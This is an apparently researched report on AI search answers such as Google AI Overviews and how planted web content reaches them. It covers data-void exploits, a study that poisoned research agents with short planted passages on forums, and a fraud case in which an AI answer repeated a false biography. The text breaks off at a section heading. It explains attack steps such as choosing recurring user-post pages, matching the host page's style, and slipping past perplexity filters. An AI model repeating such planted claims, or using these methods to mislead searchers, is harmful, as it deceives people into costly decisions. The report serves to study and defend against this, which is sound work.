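# How the position of AI answers on search pages affects reliance on manipulated content

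## Search pages, AI answers and poisoned content

A search engine answers a query with a page of links to websites, with advertisements and boxes of information above or among them. Since 2024, Google has also shown a short reply written by a language model, called an AI Overview, at the top of many of these pages. Other search engines, including Microsoft's Bing and China's Baidu, show similar replies, and this report calls them all AI answers. People who want to mislead searchers can plant material on the web that ends up in an AI answer. Researchers have begun to measure how far readers follow such an answer, and how much of that is due to its position at the top of the page.

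*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reproduces the AI answer that Google displayed in spring 2026 for a search about that year's NFL Draft, the event at which American football teams choose new players. The answer opens with the dates (23 to 25 April) and the city (Pittsburgh), sets out the schedule round by round, and ends with the television channels. Someone who only wanted the date could get it from this answer and read no further.

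Links to some of the source pages appear next to the AI answer. In April 2025, Google showed at most three of these links beside the answer on a desktop screen, with a button for the rest, and a phone might show none until the reader tapped "Show more" (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). The layout keeps changing. Google enlarged the AI answer on some searches (Schoon, 2026, *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*), and in October 2026 it began putting more links inside the text (Gangwar, 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*).

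The ordinary links appear below all this. Readers cannot switch the AI answer off, but they can scroll past it or choose a "Web" filter after searching, which leaves only text links, as Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains.

The answer box, an older feature that Google calls a featured snippet, looks much like an AI answer at a glance. It shows a passage copied from one web page above the links. An AI answer blends several pages into new sentences, so a reader has no single original to check it against.

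### How an AI answer comes about

Google shows AI answers for only some queries. According to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), it adds one when the answer should help beyond the usual results and Google has high confidence in its quality. It aims not to show them for sensitive or dangerous topics, sometimes for breaking news, and for "data voids", which are searches for which the web has little good material. Google does not publish the exact criteria.

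When a search calls for an AI answer, the model turns the query into several, a step Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The system might also search for the best weedkillers, chemical-free ways to clear the weeds, and ways to keep them from coming back. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages for these searches from the index, its stored record of the web. A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes a summary from the text of those pages, and the results page shows it with links to supporting pages. Engineers call this general method retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model draws on documents the system has just looked up as well as what it learned in training.

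Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery counted a median of eight cited pages per answer, with a range from one to 32. Nearly 30% of the cited sites were not among the first-page links for the same query. Fan-out is a likely reason, since some of the cited pages come from searches the reader never typed.

### How often AI answers appear

Estimates run from 14% of searches to 97%, and the spread comes largely from which queries the researchers send.

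The clearest evidence that AI answers have become more common comes from *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026). The researchers sent Google the same set of roughly 12,000 queries (11,372 according to their supplement) in late 2024 and again in 2025. Because the queries stayed the same, changes in the results reflect what Google did, not how people search. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. The number of countries where AI answers appeared rose from seven to 229, though China, Iran and Cuba still had none. The share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%, based on only 74 queries.

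Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found a far lower figure in a far larger set of queries. Over 40 days in March and April 2026 they sent 55,393 queries from Google's own lists of trending American searches, and 13.7% brought up an AI answer. Two thirds of the queries that Aral and colleagues used were questions, most of them from research collections of factual questions. Only about 8% of the trending searches were questions, and half of the whole set concerned sport. Of the trending questions, 64.7% produced an AI answer, against 9.5% of the other queries, and for questions beginning with "how" the rate was 84.3%. Applying the rates for questions and other queries to the mix in the earlier study gives an expected share of about 46%. Phrasing therefore explains more than half of the gap between 13.7% and 67%, and the lower figure does not mean that Google had cut back on AI answers. Subject matter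 may explain some of the rest, because trending searches lean towards live events.

Neither set is a sample of what people ordinarily type. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center came closer by recording the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. They found an AI answer on about 18% of the participants' Google searches. By contrast, *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports an AI answer for 97.0% of 499 English queries.

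| Study | Queries | When | Share with an AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 fixed queries, mostly questions (US figures) | 2024, then 2025 | 42%, then 67% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Real searches by 900 US adults | March 2025 | about 18% |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | 55,393 trending US searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% (questions: 64.7%) |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | 499 English test queries | published September 2026 | 97.0% |

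To assess the risk from manipulated answers, how often AI answers appear for full questions matters more than how often they appear across all searches. People who type a full question usually want something explained, and they now get an AI answer more than half the time.

### Where planted content gets in

Poisoned content is web content planted or altered so that a search engine or AI answer repeats a false or slanted claim. Harrison Dupré reported in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (2026) that, according to the FBI, a man used it to pass himself off as an NFL player in an alleged fraud.

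An attacker has to get false text through each stage just described, beginning with the index. The attacker can build a new site, break into an existing one and insert text there, or post on a platform that is open to everyone. About one in seven of the pages cited in AI answers is on an open platform such as YouTube, Facebook or Reddit. Google's spam policies also describe white text on a white background, which its systems can read but a human visitor cannot. A reader who opened such a page to check the answer would not see the hidden text.

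Next, the search system has to fetch the page. Fan-out probably helps the attacker, because a page that ranks poorly for the reader's query may rank well for one of the side searches. Google tells site owners that producing pages for every such search to manipulate its results breaks its rules.

The planted text must then make it into the AI's summary. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines this for a related kind of tool, AI agents that run many searches and write up what they find. In the attack it describes, the attacker looks for pages that accept user posts and appear repeatedly across related searches, then adds a short passage in the style of the host page. The passage stands out if the search engine's brief extract includes it, but is less prominent among the other text if the agent loads the whole page.

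Since 15 May 2026, Google's definition of spam has explicitly included attempts to manipulate AI responses, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The change made explicit that existing rules applied. Google defines spam by technique, as any trick that deceives users or manipulates the system, whereas poisoned content, as defined above, is identified by the intended result, a false or slanted claim in the output.

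A language model can also make mistakes with no attacker involved, such as misreading the query, merging facts that do not belong together, or adding a detail that none of the fetched pages contains. After a run of embarrassing errors in 2024, Google argued in *AI Overviews* that its answers generally do not invent things and that mistakes usually have other causes, such as a misinterpreted query. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked claims in AI answers against the pages cited for them and found 11% unsupported. A poisoned claim would pass that check because the planted page supports it. Making the model more faithful to its sources would therefore do nothing against poisoning and might help the attacker.

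### Planted errors as a stand-in

A false sentence that an attacker planted looks the same on screen as one that the model made up, so experimenters can study its effect without carrying out an attack. They write a wrong or slanted answer themselves, insert it into a results page, and compare the people who saw it with people who saw something else. This gives them full control over the wording and position without publishing falsehoods on the open web.

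An experiment that changes only the AI answer leaves out much of a real attack, most importantly its effect on the links below the answer. In the experiment, those links may still be accurate, so a reader who scrolls down can discover the error. A real attacker may have planted several pages that support the false answer. About 70% of the sites cited in an AI answer also appear among the first-page links for the same query, so a site that feeds a falsehood into the answer will often appear again below it and look like independent confirmation. Experiments with accurate links therefore probably understate the harm to readers who scroll.

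Attackers can also pick obscure names, new products or niche questions, where few good pages contradict them, while experimenters often need topics with a known correct answer. In another respect, the experiments exaggerate the problem, because every participant in the relevant group sees the planted error exactly as written. On the real web, many attempts never reach an AI answer, and those that do may be reworded or surrounded by accurate material. Experiments with planted errors estimate what happens once a falsehood is on the page, but not how often one gets there.

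### Presence and placement

If more people believe a false claim after seeing it in an AI answer at the top of the page than after seeing no AI answer, the difference could come from the answer's presence, its placement, or both. The presence effect is the change caused by showing an answer rather than none. The placement effect is the change caused by showing the same answer more prominently or earlier. A study needs at least three versions of the page to separate the two effects.

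| Version of the page | Compared with no answer | Compared with the answer in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | starting point | – |
| AI answer in the middle, among the links | presence effect | starting point |
| AI answer at the top | presence effect, with any placement effect included | placement effect |

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of readers believe the claim when there is no AI answer, 30% when the answer is in the middle of the page, and 34% when it is at the top. The answer at the top then raises belief by 14 percentage points, of which 10 remain when it moves to the middle and 4 depend on its being at the top. Most studies compare only a page with no AI answer and a page with the answer at the top, so they can measure the 14-point total but not how much of it is due to position.

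Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, used all three versions in mock results pages on publicly debated health issues, with 2,004 participants. They expected the top position to matter because of anchoring, people's tendency to judge later information against what they saw first. They also cite the related primacy effect, which is that people remember better what came first.

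Besides anchoring, position could affect reliance through visibility and perceived authority. Some readers never scroll far enough to see an answer in the middle of the page, so moving it up means that more people see it. Others may take the top spot as a sign of quality; Aral and colleagues write that the synthesis there "inherits an aura of authority". These explanations have different implications for design. If anchoring is at work, reading order matters most, and a warning further down may come too late. If visibility is at work, a less prominent answer does less harm only because fewer people read it, and it also does less good when it is correct.

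### Reliance, trust and the size of an effect

Reliance means adopting an answer as one's own belief or choice, which differs from the trust people report, usually on a rating scale. Someone may rate AI answers as untrustworthy and still repeat a date from the top of the page, or rate them highly and choose differently. Xu, Dash and colleagues measured the two separately. They asked participants what they thought about each issue, what they intended to do and which policies they supported, and also asked how trustworthy and useful they found the summary. A study that measures only ratings cannot show whether anyone acted on the answer.

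Clicks are also a poor measure of reliance, because a person who opens no links may have believed the AI answer or may have lost interest. Following a correct answer is the purpose of searching, so reliance is harmful only when the answer is wrong. Researchers call following a wrong answer over-reliance.

Studies report their results on different scales. When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a participant chose the wrong treatment, many give an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50 of 100 people choose the wrong treatment with an AI answer and 40 of 100 do without one, the odds are 50 to 50 and 40 to 60, or 1 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The difference between the two percentages is 10 points. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. Among the trending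 searches of 2026, questions were about seven times as likely as other queries to get an AI answer, but the odds ratio was about 17.

When the outcome is a score, such as agreement on a seven-point scale, researchers usually measure the effect with the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. If one group averages 4.3, the other averages 4.0, and the spread is 1.5, then d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

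## Planted content that reached AI answers

### The man who was not a 49er

On 24 August 2026, FBI agents at Boise Airport in Idaho arrested Daejon Love, a 35-year-old from Sacramento County, California, and an 18-year-old alleged partner. In *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon accuses the pair of taking about $1.3 million from 26 women in four states, and the FBI thinks there were more victims. Prosecutors allege that Love began meeting women through dating apps in February 2022, posing as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, a professional American football team, or as a rich property investor. The partner allegedly posed as his financial adviser, and they talked the women into investments that did not exist. Some women took out loans to pay. When a woman ran out of money or asked too many questions, prosecutors say,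 Love blocked her.

Love presented himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an active 49ers receiver who was out with an injury. The team and the NFL told investigators that he had never worked for them, according to Hong (2026), in *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash*. The entertainment outlet Revolt, drawing on an FBI affidavit, reports that he allegedly copied clips from real players' social media, sometimes removed identifying details, and passed the footage off as his own. He spent more than $1,160 with a maker of custom football helmets and filmed himself apparently signing a contract. Financial records also show payments for followers, likes and views.

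Some of the women grew suspicious and looked Love up. According to the affidavit, which Harrison Dupré quotes, search engines and artificial intelligence "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of his own posts. In an Instagram Story that the *Los Angeles Times* reviewed, Love also displayed a Google AI Overview with the sentence "Daejon Love is a wide receiver for the San Francisco 49ers" and remarked, "That's Google. That's not me, that's Google." He then pointed to an injured finger to explain why he was not playing.

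A federal grand jury has indicted Love for conspiracy to commit wire fraud, but he pleaded not guilty on 13 October and his trial is due to start on 15 December 2026, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026).

The evidence about AI is thinner than the headlines suggested. The quoted passage of the affidavit mentions search engines alongside AI and does not name Google, so some of the women may have seen only ordinary results. The prosecutors' release does not mention AI. The link to AI Overviews in particular rests on the Instagram Story, and it is unclear how many of the women saw it or whether any of them sent money because an AI answer had reassured her. Love also had more convincing ways to win the women's trust. Investigators believe he used an app to fake bank balances, including one above $30 million, and the pair allegedly showed women invented profits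 on three-way video calls.

There is also no sign that Love wrote his posts for search engines. He aimed them at women on dating apps, and the search systems picked them up. Under a strict definition of "poisoned content", which requires intent to get a falsehood repeated, the case is borderline until he began showing people the result.

### Names that nobody else has written about

When the trick worked, it was because almost nobody else had written about Daejon Love. A search for a real player brings up team pages, match reports and statistics, while a search for someone without a public record brings up mostly his own posts about himself. Love's name is missing from the 49ers' list of players, but nobody had published a page saying he was not on the team, so a system that summarises the pages it finds had no source that contradicted his account. Google aims not to show AI answers where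 the web has little good material, yet it showed one here.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) covers false claims planted in gaps of this kind. Some of its test cases attach a false claim to a real event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. Others make up a term and define it. In these scenarios, the attacker first mentions the claim or term in conversation or a social media post, and the targets then search for it. An attacker who supplies the search term doesn't need to outrank anyone on a popular query. In the fraud case, too, the women heard Love's name from Love and then searched for it.

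*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) set out to measure how often such inventions reach answers on live services. The researchers made up ten harmless subjects, including products, places, foods and an abstract concept, and gave each distinctive details that they could recognise later. They published one post about each subject on each of three open platforms: YouTube, the Chinese portal Sohu and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Once a day for the next seven days, they asked ten AI search services three questions about each subject, for a total of 210 answers per subject and 2,100 in all.

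About 35% of the 210 answers about the abstract concept drew on the planted posts, and these answers came from six of the ten services. Across all ten subjects, Perplexity and two Chinese services, Doubao and Yuanbao, cited the posts most widely, while DeepSeek cited none of them. The posts about one subject never reached the answers, apparently because the services misread its name or turned it into something else. In English, four tools cited the made-up concept within a week, but the other topics mostly went uncited, according to Southern (2026) in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

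The researchers counted a subject as a success if even one of its 210 answers cited a post or repeated one of the distinctive details. Because that bar is low, the share of affected answers is a better guide than the number of successful subjects. The conditions were also close to ideal for an attacker, since no one else had ever written about the subjects. Even then, poisoning was unreliable, and results depended heavily on the service and the topic.

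### Thirteen words in a forum thread

Most searches are about subjects that many people have written about, so an attacker's content has to compete with other sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, is the most detailed study of this situation. The researchers gave 176 questions to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source agents that search the web and write reports. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch, dating apps, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a cable subscription.

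When nobody was interfering, between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents fetched were on platforms where anyone can post, mainly Reddit, and the same pages kept turning up. OmniThink fetched one YouTube video for 11 different questions in a product-comparison topic. An attacker therefore does not have to guess the wording of a question, because a comment on one popular thread can reach the answers to many questions.

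To run the attack, the researchers placed their own software between each agent and the search service. The software altered results only when a search returned the target page, adding about 13 words in praise of an invented product, business or service to the short extract that came with the link. These extracts are normally about 25 words long. The researchers put nothing false on the real web. In one run, a 12-word recommendation for a non-existent restaurant called Sol Azteca, added to the extract for a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas, led Co-STORM to describe the place as "highly recommended" in a list of otherwise ordinary suggestions.

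| Research agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention (all questions) | Report named it (when the page came back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The most widely repeated figures are those in the last column. Truelogic's summary for marketers, *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026), reports that 13 planted words got into 38–51% of research sessions. That range applies only when the search had already returned the altered page. Across all questions, the attack worked in 22–37% of reports, and altering three pages instead of one raised this to 33–46%. When the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of short extracts, with about 130 planted words at the end, the rate was 18–31%, although the planted text made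 up less than 4% of the retrieved text.

The agent's design affected how often the inventions appeared in reports, but the subject mattered more. OmniThink, which keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the question, named the inventions least often when it used short extracts. When searches returned the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect that a new roadside service blends into a discussion of alternatives, whereas the language model is more cautious about an unfamiliar coin. The attack failed on weight-loss supplements because none of the agents' searches returned the target page.

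After the researchers released a draft of the paper, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying this sort of manipulation, and changed how they policed posts. The researchers then ran another simulation on Co-STORM, using 460 supplement questions adapted from such forums. In 46 of the reports, or 10%, the agent recommended a compound that does not exist.

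The study did not attack Google's AI Overviews, so these percentages are not rates for that product. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024 that is far weaker than those behind today's commercial services. A stronger model might be better at spotting an odd recommendation, or better at fitting it smoothly into an answer. For two commercial products the researchers could only count sources, since a real test would have meant publishing falsehoods. Pages from open platforms made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so a company can build a research tool that rarely cites such pages.

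In 2024, a Google AI Overview advised a user to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. The person who posted it was not trying to manipulate AI answers, which Google's search engine did not yet have.

### Google's spam rules and the difficulty of applying them

The Cornell paper appeared on 22 May 2026, a week after Google explicitly added manipulating AI answers to its definition of spam, according to Search Engine Land. On 24 June Google rolled out a spam update, a change to the systems that look for violations. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the paper as the reason to expect trouble in applying the rule.

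A search engine can demote or remove a spammer's own website with little harm to anyone else. A planted comment is harder to deal with because it sits in a thread that other people wrote in good faith, on a platform that had no part in the deception, and demoting the thread also buries their advice. The Cornell researchers blocked eight open platforms, including Reddit and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's searches. This stops the attack on those platforms, but not on smaller forums or hacked websites. They say blocking lowers quality, but an automated grader's average mark fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the real loss is larger because such graders reward polished writing and barely lower their marks when first-hand experience is missing. That is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it.

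Filters that look for strange text also perform poorly. A standard defence measures perplexity, or how surprising a passage looks to a language model, on the assumption that an attacker's text will be garbled. Here the planted sentences were smoother than the real comments around them, so such a filter would discard genuine posts and keep the fakes. Three of these detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another option is to have a language model read every extract from an open platform before the agent uses it. The researchers estimated that this would require 7% to 11% more model calls, which a large company could manage, but they did not measure how much planted content it would catch.

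They also found that a poisoned report does not look different from a clean one. On one measure of similarity, where 1 means identical in meaning, poisoned reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 against the clean report on the same question, while pairs of clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. This comparison favors the attack, because two reports on the same question will resemble each other more than reports on different ones. Comparing two clean runs of the same question would have been fairer. Still, a report in which only one restaurant has changed is hard to flag with any measure of overall similarity.

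Intent is even harder to determine, because a satisfied customer and a paid promoter may write the same sentence, though only the promoter is breaking the rules. Love's posts show another difficulty. A false biography on a personal Instagram account has none of the usual marks of spam, such as hidden text or mass-produced pages, so Google would need to know who plays for the 49ers to see that it is false.

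AI answers seem to have become more resistant to manipulation that has an obvious mark. Some companies, for example, publish "best of" lists and put themselves first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis by Ray, a search consultant, which found that AI Overviews now cite such lists 38% less than before. It also found that 83% of the time, an AI answer that cited one of these lists left out the company that had ranked itself first. The drop in citations may come from enforcement or from an unrelated change in how Google chooses sources. The 83% figure is better evidence of resistance, since it means that an AI answer can cite a page without repeating its self-promotion. But a self-ranking list shows the publisher's name at the top of both the page and the list, a clue that an anonymous comment doesn't offer.

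### Better sources and better scores

There is a good case that AI answers are well sourced overall. Xu and colleagues gave each website a numerical credibility score and found that, on trending searches in spring 2026, the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than the first-page links shown with them. Aral and colleagues had found the reverse using a different, earlier set of queries. They had also sorted websites into broad classes, which put a careful newspaper and a partisan one in the same class if both had editors.

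That finding is less useful for judging poisoning because the score applies to the whole website. A Reddit thread of expert advice has the same score as one with a planted comment, and a reputable site keeps its good score after it is hacked. Many of the cited sites also do not appear among the first-page links, so a reader who checks an AI answer by scrolling down will often not see the page behind a particular claim. That reader would have to open the source from the answer itself, which few people do.

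Accuracy has improved as well. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the AI start-up Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. Oumi sent Google 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short, known answers. The AI answers were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. SimpleQA is also harder than everyday searching, because its makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Oumi marked the answers with an AI model, which can make mistakes too. The true error rate on ordinary factual searches may well be below 9%.

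Over the same period the answers became harder to check. The share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 11% of unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found, because Oumi counted whole answers and Xu and colleagues counted single claims, with a dozen or so per answer on average. If each of 13 claims had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the rest, about 78% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

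These benchmark scores don't tell us much about targeted poisoning, because they are averages over questions chosen by the benchmark's makers. Those questions have settled answers, and they tend to have several good pages behind them and no one with a motive to plant a false one. An attacker looks for questions with few good pages, where planting a false one would be useful. An AI system could therefore answer every SimpleQA question correctly and still describe Love as a wide receiver.

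Accuracy tests also miss attacks that affect few searches. If poisoned content spoils one search in 10,000, overall accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little for a test of a few thousand questions to detect, yet people who type that query may get the false answer nearly every time. Benchmark errors are also scattered. For example, an AI Overview drew on pages that disagreed and gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, a mistake that benefited nobody. Attackers choose the errors they plant, usually to steer people towards a payment.

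General improvements to a model help somewhat. A model that is more careful about conflicting pages or unknown cryptocurrencies will make fewer accidental mistakes and be harder to poison. This care helps little when the only available pages agree with the attacker.

### The comparison that no incident supplies

If the allegations against Love are all true, a woman who searched for his name in 2025 would probably have found his Instagram and LinkedIn profiles, with their 49ers gear and bought followers, among the ordinary links. The case is not enough to determine whether those links alone would have reassured her. The investigators mention search engines and AI in the same sentence, and their list of 26 victims includes only women who sent money, so it omits anyone who searched, found the results unconvincing and stopped replying.

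Love's remark about Google suggests that he thought a statement with Google's name on it would be more convincing than his own profile. He had years of practice at persuading people, so he may have been right. But the remark is only evidence of what he expected, since he never compared how similar women responded to the same lie from each source. The experiments with invented topics and altered forum threads don't test this either, because they stop when the falsehood appears in an answer, before anyone has read it.

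To test how AI answers affect reliance on a false claim, researchers would need to show the claim to two groups of similar people, one in an ordinary link and the other in an AI answer. Years before AI answers existed, researchers began running similar experiments in which they changed the order of ordinary links.

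## Reordering ordinary search links: the election experiments

### The pull of the top link

The earliest of these experiments, at Cornell University, tested whether a search engine could treat a click as a sign that a page was good, which would be unsafe if people clicked the top link just because it came first. For *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) had 22 students use Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while hidden software changed the results pages before they appeared. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two links swapped, and a third saw the whole list, usually ten links, in reverse order. None of the students suspected anything.

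Separate judges then saw the links in random order and rated how relevant each one looked. On 79 results pages from the normal and swapped groups, they rated the top two links as equally relevant. Students clicked only the first link on 20 of those pages and only the second on four. Relevance also affected their choices. In the swapped group, when the top link was more relevant, students clicked only that link 15 times and only the second once. When the second was more relevant, they still clicked only the top link 10 times and only the second seven times. An earlier round with unaltered pages and an eye tracker had shown that students looked at the first two links about equally often, so overlooking the second link does not explain their preference for the first.

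Reversing the order of the ten results moved the average clicked position from 2.66 to 4.03. If the students had chosen the same links regardless of position, the average would have risen to about 8.3, so the actual increase was roughly a quarter of that.

*In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, also found that students favoured higher links even when the extracts were less relevant. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the two papers share most of their authors and the study described in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) also had 22 Cornell undergraduates and ten questions. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found that the trust had weakened but persisted.

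### Thirty web pages in different orders

People can click a link without believing what it leads to. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, of a small non-profit research institute in California, published five experiments on whether the order of links could change how people vote. They called the result the Search Engine Manipulation Effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* as part of his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

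Each participant read short biographies of the candidates and said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that showed 30 real results, six to a page. Afterwards they answered the voting question again. Every group could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. Independent raters had scored how strongly each page favoured one candidate. One group saw the results ranked from most favourable to candidate A to most favourable to candidate B, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

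The first three experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each. They used the 2010 Australian election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans would know little about either candidate. The fourth repeated the test online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth involved 2,150 people in India who had not yet voted in the 2014 general election. Each saw rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group.

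In the first experiment, every result on the first page favoured the same candidate, and a quarter of the people in the two biased groups noticed the bias. In the second, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one opposing result into fourth place, and 15% noticed. In the third, they moved an opposing result into third place, and nobody noticed. The share was 8.6% in the online American study and 0.5% in India. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers avoided asking about bias directly. They counted only people who said that something about the rankings had bothered them and then used words such as "biased" to explain it.

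### Why 39% is not 39 points

Epstein and Robertson reported their results as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase, among people who saw a slanted ranking, in the number who preferred the candidate it favoured. The formula is (x′ − x) / x, where x is that number before the search and x′ is the number after it.

In the online American study, 1,400 people saw a slanted ranking. Before searching, 701 of them preferred the candidate it favoured, and afterwards 961 did. The gain of 260 people was a 37.1% increase in the candidate's supporters, but the candidate's share of the vote rose by only 18.6 percentage points, from 50.1% to 68.6%.

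| Experiment | People shown a slanted ranking | Supporters of the favoured candidate, before and after | Vote manipulation power | Rise in vote share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1, no disguise | 68 | 31, then 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego 2, light disguise | 68 | 30, then 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego 3, stronger disguise | 68 | 30, then 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US online | 1,400 | 701, then 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
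| India | 2,150 | 728, then 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

When two candidates start level, vote manipulation power is twice the rise in the favoured candidate's vote share, because only half the group initially supported that candidate. With three candidates, it is about three times the rise. In an evenly split group of 1,000, a vote manipulation power of 39% means that the favoured candidate's supporters increased from 500 to 695. A rise of 39 percentage points would have taken them to 890.

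In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticises the measure for adding together the gains of rival candidates in separate groups, when a real manipulator would favour only one. For India, Zweig puts the effect at 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. The 2015 paper also describes vote manipulation power as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which overstates how many are swayed. Its calculation of the lead that could be overturned still works, at least for a two-way race in which undecided voters start evenly split. In its example, 80% of the electorate has internet access, 10% of those people are undecided, and vote manipulation power is 25%. The paper concludes that slanted rankings could overturn a lead of 2 points. The undecided voters are 8% of the electorate, with 4% supporting each candidate. A 25% gain for one candidate changes the split to 5% and 3%,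 which is a 2-point lead, although only 1% of the electorate has changed sides.

Two larger figures that often appear in accounts of this research have weaker support. The paper's abstract says slanted rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". In India the result was 10.6%, and it reached 19.8% only after the researchers removed 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argued that a search company would not show the slanted ranking to such voters. But they identified these people by their reactions, and removing people who reacted in the opposite direction will always enlarge an effect. The other figure, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the American online study, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. Zweig points out that if enough small groups are examined, one will show an extreme value by chance.

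### Warnings and alternated results

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues at Northeastern University repeated the online experiment with a new election and tried to weaken the effect in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). They recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries, 86% of them in the United States, during the last days of the 2015 British campaign, with David Cameron and Ed Miliband as the candidates. Among participants who saw no warning, vote manipulation power was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%.

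A second set of participants saw a banner with a caution symbol above the results, stating that the ranking was biased towards a named candidate. A third set saw the banner and a label beside every result showing which candidate it favoured.

| Results page | Vote manipulation power | Rise in vote share (points) | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted ranking, no warning | 39.0% | 19.1 | 8.1% |
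| Slanted ranking, banner | 22.1% | 11.0 | 21.5% |
| Slanted ranking, banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5 | 23.4% |

The banner cut the effect by a little over two fifths, and the banner with labels cut it by almost two thirds. The labels also led people to open more of the lower results, especially around the sixteenth, where the labels switched from one candidate to the other. Every warning was accurate because human raters had scored each page in advance. A search engine facing poisoned content would first have to find out which page was false, and could then remove the page instead of adding a warning.

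Epstein and colleagues found that the effect disappeared only when pages favouring Cameron alternated with pages favouring Miliband. Of the 400 people who saw alternated results without a warning, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, a net movement of 3 points. In total, 91 people (23%) changed their vote, compared with 26% of those who saw a slanted ranking. Reading about the candidates, or indecision, therefore changed almost as many votes when the results alternated as when they were slanted, and the slanted ranking mostly made the changes go in the same direction.

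Alternating search results between two sides suits a question where both sides are legitimate. If one claim is true and the other is planted, alternation would give the false claim half of the top positions.

Oddly, in both papers, people who noticed the slant without being warned moved further towards the favoured candidate than people who noticed nothing (67.9% against 36.8% in the 2017 experiment). With a warning banner, the order reversed (16.7% against 23.6%). The researchers suggest that unwarned people took a one-sided list as a sign that the candidate must be good. Another explanation is that the few who commented on the slant may have read more of the results, and so seen more of the favourable pages.

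### Five easy searches

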